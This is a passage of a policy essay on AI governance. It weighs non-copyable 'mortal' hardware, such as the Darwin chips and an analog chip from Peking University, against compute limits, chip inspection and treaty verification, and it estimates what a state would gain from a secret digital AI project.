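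Darwin Monkey runs a brain-inspired version of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, which suggests its developers can load it with knowledge acquired elsewhere. Zhejiang University says the system can reason, write and solve mathematical problems. The university doesn't compare it with graphics processors running the same model, so a buyer can't tell from the 2,000-watt figure whether Darwin Monkey uses less energy.

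Zhu and colleagues acknowledge funding from China's national research programme and from Zhejiang Province, but do not give the amounts. The university's stated goals are lower energy use, better tools for studying the brain and progress towards artificial general intelligence.

### Peking University's analog chip

A team led by Zhong Sun at Peking University has built an analog device from resistive memory, a category that includes the memristors described earlier. The device solves matrix equations, finding the inputs that would produce a known output. Running a language model is a different task, although some training methods solve such equations.

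In Peking University's *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), the researchers said their approach "could offer" 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors at the same precision. The higher speed depends on future improvements, but the headline of Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* says the device is 1,000 times faster than high-end Nvidia processors. The team also tested the device on detecting wireless signals, where it performed about as well as a digital processor.

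The numbers stored in such a device come from outside it. In a section of *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024), Sun, Piergiulio Mannocci and Yimao Cai describe storing a matrix as conductances, the way IBM's chips store weights. They add that one type of resistive memory can replace another. In principle, the contents can therefore be copied, even between chips made of different materials.

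Sun's stated motives are technical. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), a review he co-wrote, cites the energy use of AI data centres and the difficulty of making digital chips denser and faster.

### Export controls as a motive

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, which gives the Chinese government a reason to support hardware that needs neither. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 emphasises technological self-reliance (Caixin Global, 2025). China's large models depend heavily on American chips, and the country may develop alternative kinds of chip and AI, according to another Caixin Global article. Tom's Hardware's *China doubles US research output on next-gen chips amid export bans* reports that neuromorphic and optical chips fall outside the existing controls because their progress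 doesn't depend on ever smaller transistors.

The Darwin chips fit this strategy. Darwin3's 22-nanometre process is several generations old, and Zhejiang University lists domestic wafer manufacturing among the project's achievements. But it is mostly journalists who link the chips to export controls, while the researchers write about energy and the brain.

A shortage of advanced chips also makes copying more valuable. If China can train only a few frontier models, it has a strong incentive to run each one on as many machines as possible.

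### What the 2026 initiatives commit anyone to

Without a national interest in mortal hardware, states would adopt it only through an agreement. Several initiatives in September 2026 made some kind of coordination on AI look more likely.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedded evaluators, coordination of the industry's pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, but neither company's promise limits how many copies of a model it can run.

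On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The arrangement commits the two governments to talk but sets no limit on either country's AI.

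None of these reported terms concerns non-copyable hardware. The largest act of restraint that autumn was a six-week training delay that Anthropic undertook alone.

### Defining a mortal machine

A rule requiring mortal hardware would first have to define which machines qualify. Banning digital chips would still allow copyable weights, because IBM's analog chips load theirs from a file. Requiring a machine to learn on its own hardware would also allow them, because Darwin3 does that and stores the results digitally.

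A better definition would be based on a direct test of copying. Inspectors could train a device, extract whatever they could from it and load the result into a second device. The first device would count as mortal if the second performed badly. The rule would need a threshold for the second device's performance, and the experiments described earlier show that choosing one would be hard. Jin and Chaffey's copied weights did much better on well-matched circuits than on poorly matched ones, so the same design could pass or fail depending on how precisely a factory made it.

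The rule would also have to specify how much extraction effort a device must withstand. A device that resists a week's work might not resist a year's, and a new method could make thousands of approved machines copyable at once. The second device could also learn from the first by distillation. A strict rule would have to ban this, even though a mortal machine may need it to teach its successor.

### Inspecting chips and data centres

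Looking at a memristor chip wouldn't reveal whether anyone has a copy of its weights. A chip that learned in place can look identical to one that received its weights from a file or sent readings to a computer during training. Inspectors would have to establish that no copy exists anywhere, and a trillion 16-bit weights take up only 2 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive.

Finding forbidden chips is easier. If 1% of the processors in a data centre are forbidden, an inspector who tests 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the share is 0.1%, the inspector needs about 3,000 tests for the same chance. This works only if the inspector knows the data centre exists and can get inside.

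Existing digital chips are a bigger problem. Hospitals, weather services and game players use the same kinds of processor as AI companies, so governments could hardly destroy all these chips. They would instead have to check that nobody was using large groups of them for AI. Model weights that developers have already released would remain on private drives, and no government could be sure of deleting every copy.

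### What a secret digital project would gain

A cheat gains more from making copies when everyone else can make fewer. The earlier formula, in which output is proportional to running computation times training computation, gives a rough estimate of this gain. Suppose a country's AI industry produces 100 units of output with ordinary digital hardware. A secret digital project in another country has 5% as much computation for training and 5% as much for running, so it produces 5% of 5% of 100 units, or 0.25 units.

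The table compares the project with the first country's industry under different rules. The mortal fleets have 100,000 devices, use as much energy as the digital industry and learn without sharing.

| Rule that the first country follows | Its output | Secret project's output as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 0.25% |
| Training limited to a tenth of its former size | 10 | 2.5% |
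| Training limited to 1/500 of its former size | 0.2 | 125% |
| Mortal hardware, k = 100 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Mortal hardware, k = 10 | 0.1 | 250% |

A severe limit on training also makes cheating attractive, so the problem isn't unique to mortal hardware. But the table favours the mortal fleets, because it ignores how long each device would take to learn and assumes that running a system more can make up for a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold cut in training.

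A government that cheats may not have to train a new model. It could keep the weights of a frontier model from before the agreement and run them on hidden chips. At 32 processors per copy, a thousand copies would need 32,000 processors and about 43 megawatts. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the same site could train a new frontier model in about nine months.

Countries that complied would also share the weakness of a company that had given up its digital chips. If another country broke the agreement, they couldn't quickly respond by racing, whereas under a limit on training they could resume large runs within weeks.

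### Limiting computation instead

Researchers have published schemes for verifying limits on training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The owner of the data centre would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that these records account for the snapshots. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

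This kind of checking relies on copyability. An inspector can repeat part of a digital training run on another machine and compare the results, allowing for the small rounding differences that Cooper and colleagues measured. Nobody could repeat a mortal device's training this way, so mortal machines would be harder to inspect than the digital machines they replaced.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a five-hundredth of the frontier run assumed in the earlier examples. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 16 of them would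 need about five years to reach the limit. Anyone who cheated would have to hide a much larger group of chips to gain much.

The same monitoring could limit the number of running copies. If a copy needs 32 processors, a country with 320,000 registered processors can run at most 10,000 copies at once. As software became more efficient, each copy would need fewer processors, so inspectors would have to lower the number allowed.

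Together, these limits would achieve much of what people want from mortal hardware. There would be fewer AI systems, they would improve more slowly, and governments would know which data centres to switch off. States could start with the chips they already have instead of waiting for an invention. They could also set the limits at any level and change them later, whereas giving up copying is close to all or nothing.

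To enforce a rule requiring mortal hardware, governments would still have to monitor every large group of digital chips for secret AI, which is most of what a limit on training requires. They would also have to test the mortal machines.

### The case for a physical limit

Under a limit on computation, governments keep their chips and promise to restrict how they use them. A government that withdrew from the agreement and took over a data centre with 100,000 processors could train a frontier model in about three months. In a world with only mortal machines, it would first have to obtain the processors, which would give other countries more time to notice and react.

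That extra time comes from the absence of digital AI chips, though, and governments could agree to destroy some of their stock and limit production without building any mortal hardware. Factories would still make digital chips for phones and cars under either agreement, and their owners could eventually return to making AI chips.

Limits on training also weaken over time. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, as the estimates cited earlier suggest, in less than six years developers could match today's 5 × 10^26-operation model without exceeding the 10^24 limit. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well. Better algorithms would help mortal machines too, but each machine would still have to learn separately.

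A more distinctive advantage of mortal hardware is that a model trained on it within an agreement's limit couldn't leak and run on small groups of unmonitored chips, as a digital model could. This matters most if even small models become dangerous, because inspectors can't watch every computer.

Digital chips can also be physically limited. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines processors that exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of others. Their owner couldn't combine them into a large training cluster without defeating the restriction, but could still copy models and repair faults. For a government that doesn't trust its rivals' promises, this would be much easier than waiting for mortal hardware.

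The national chip programmes could undermine either kind of agreement. Tracking AI chips is practical partly because few factories can make the most advanced ones. ARIA wants to reduce dependence on those factories, and Zhejiang University's chips already use an older process. If hardware like this becomes good enough for frontier AI, many more factories could supply a secret project, and inspectors would have to monitor all of them.
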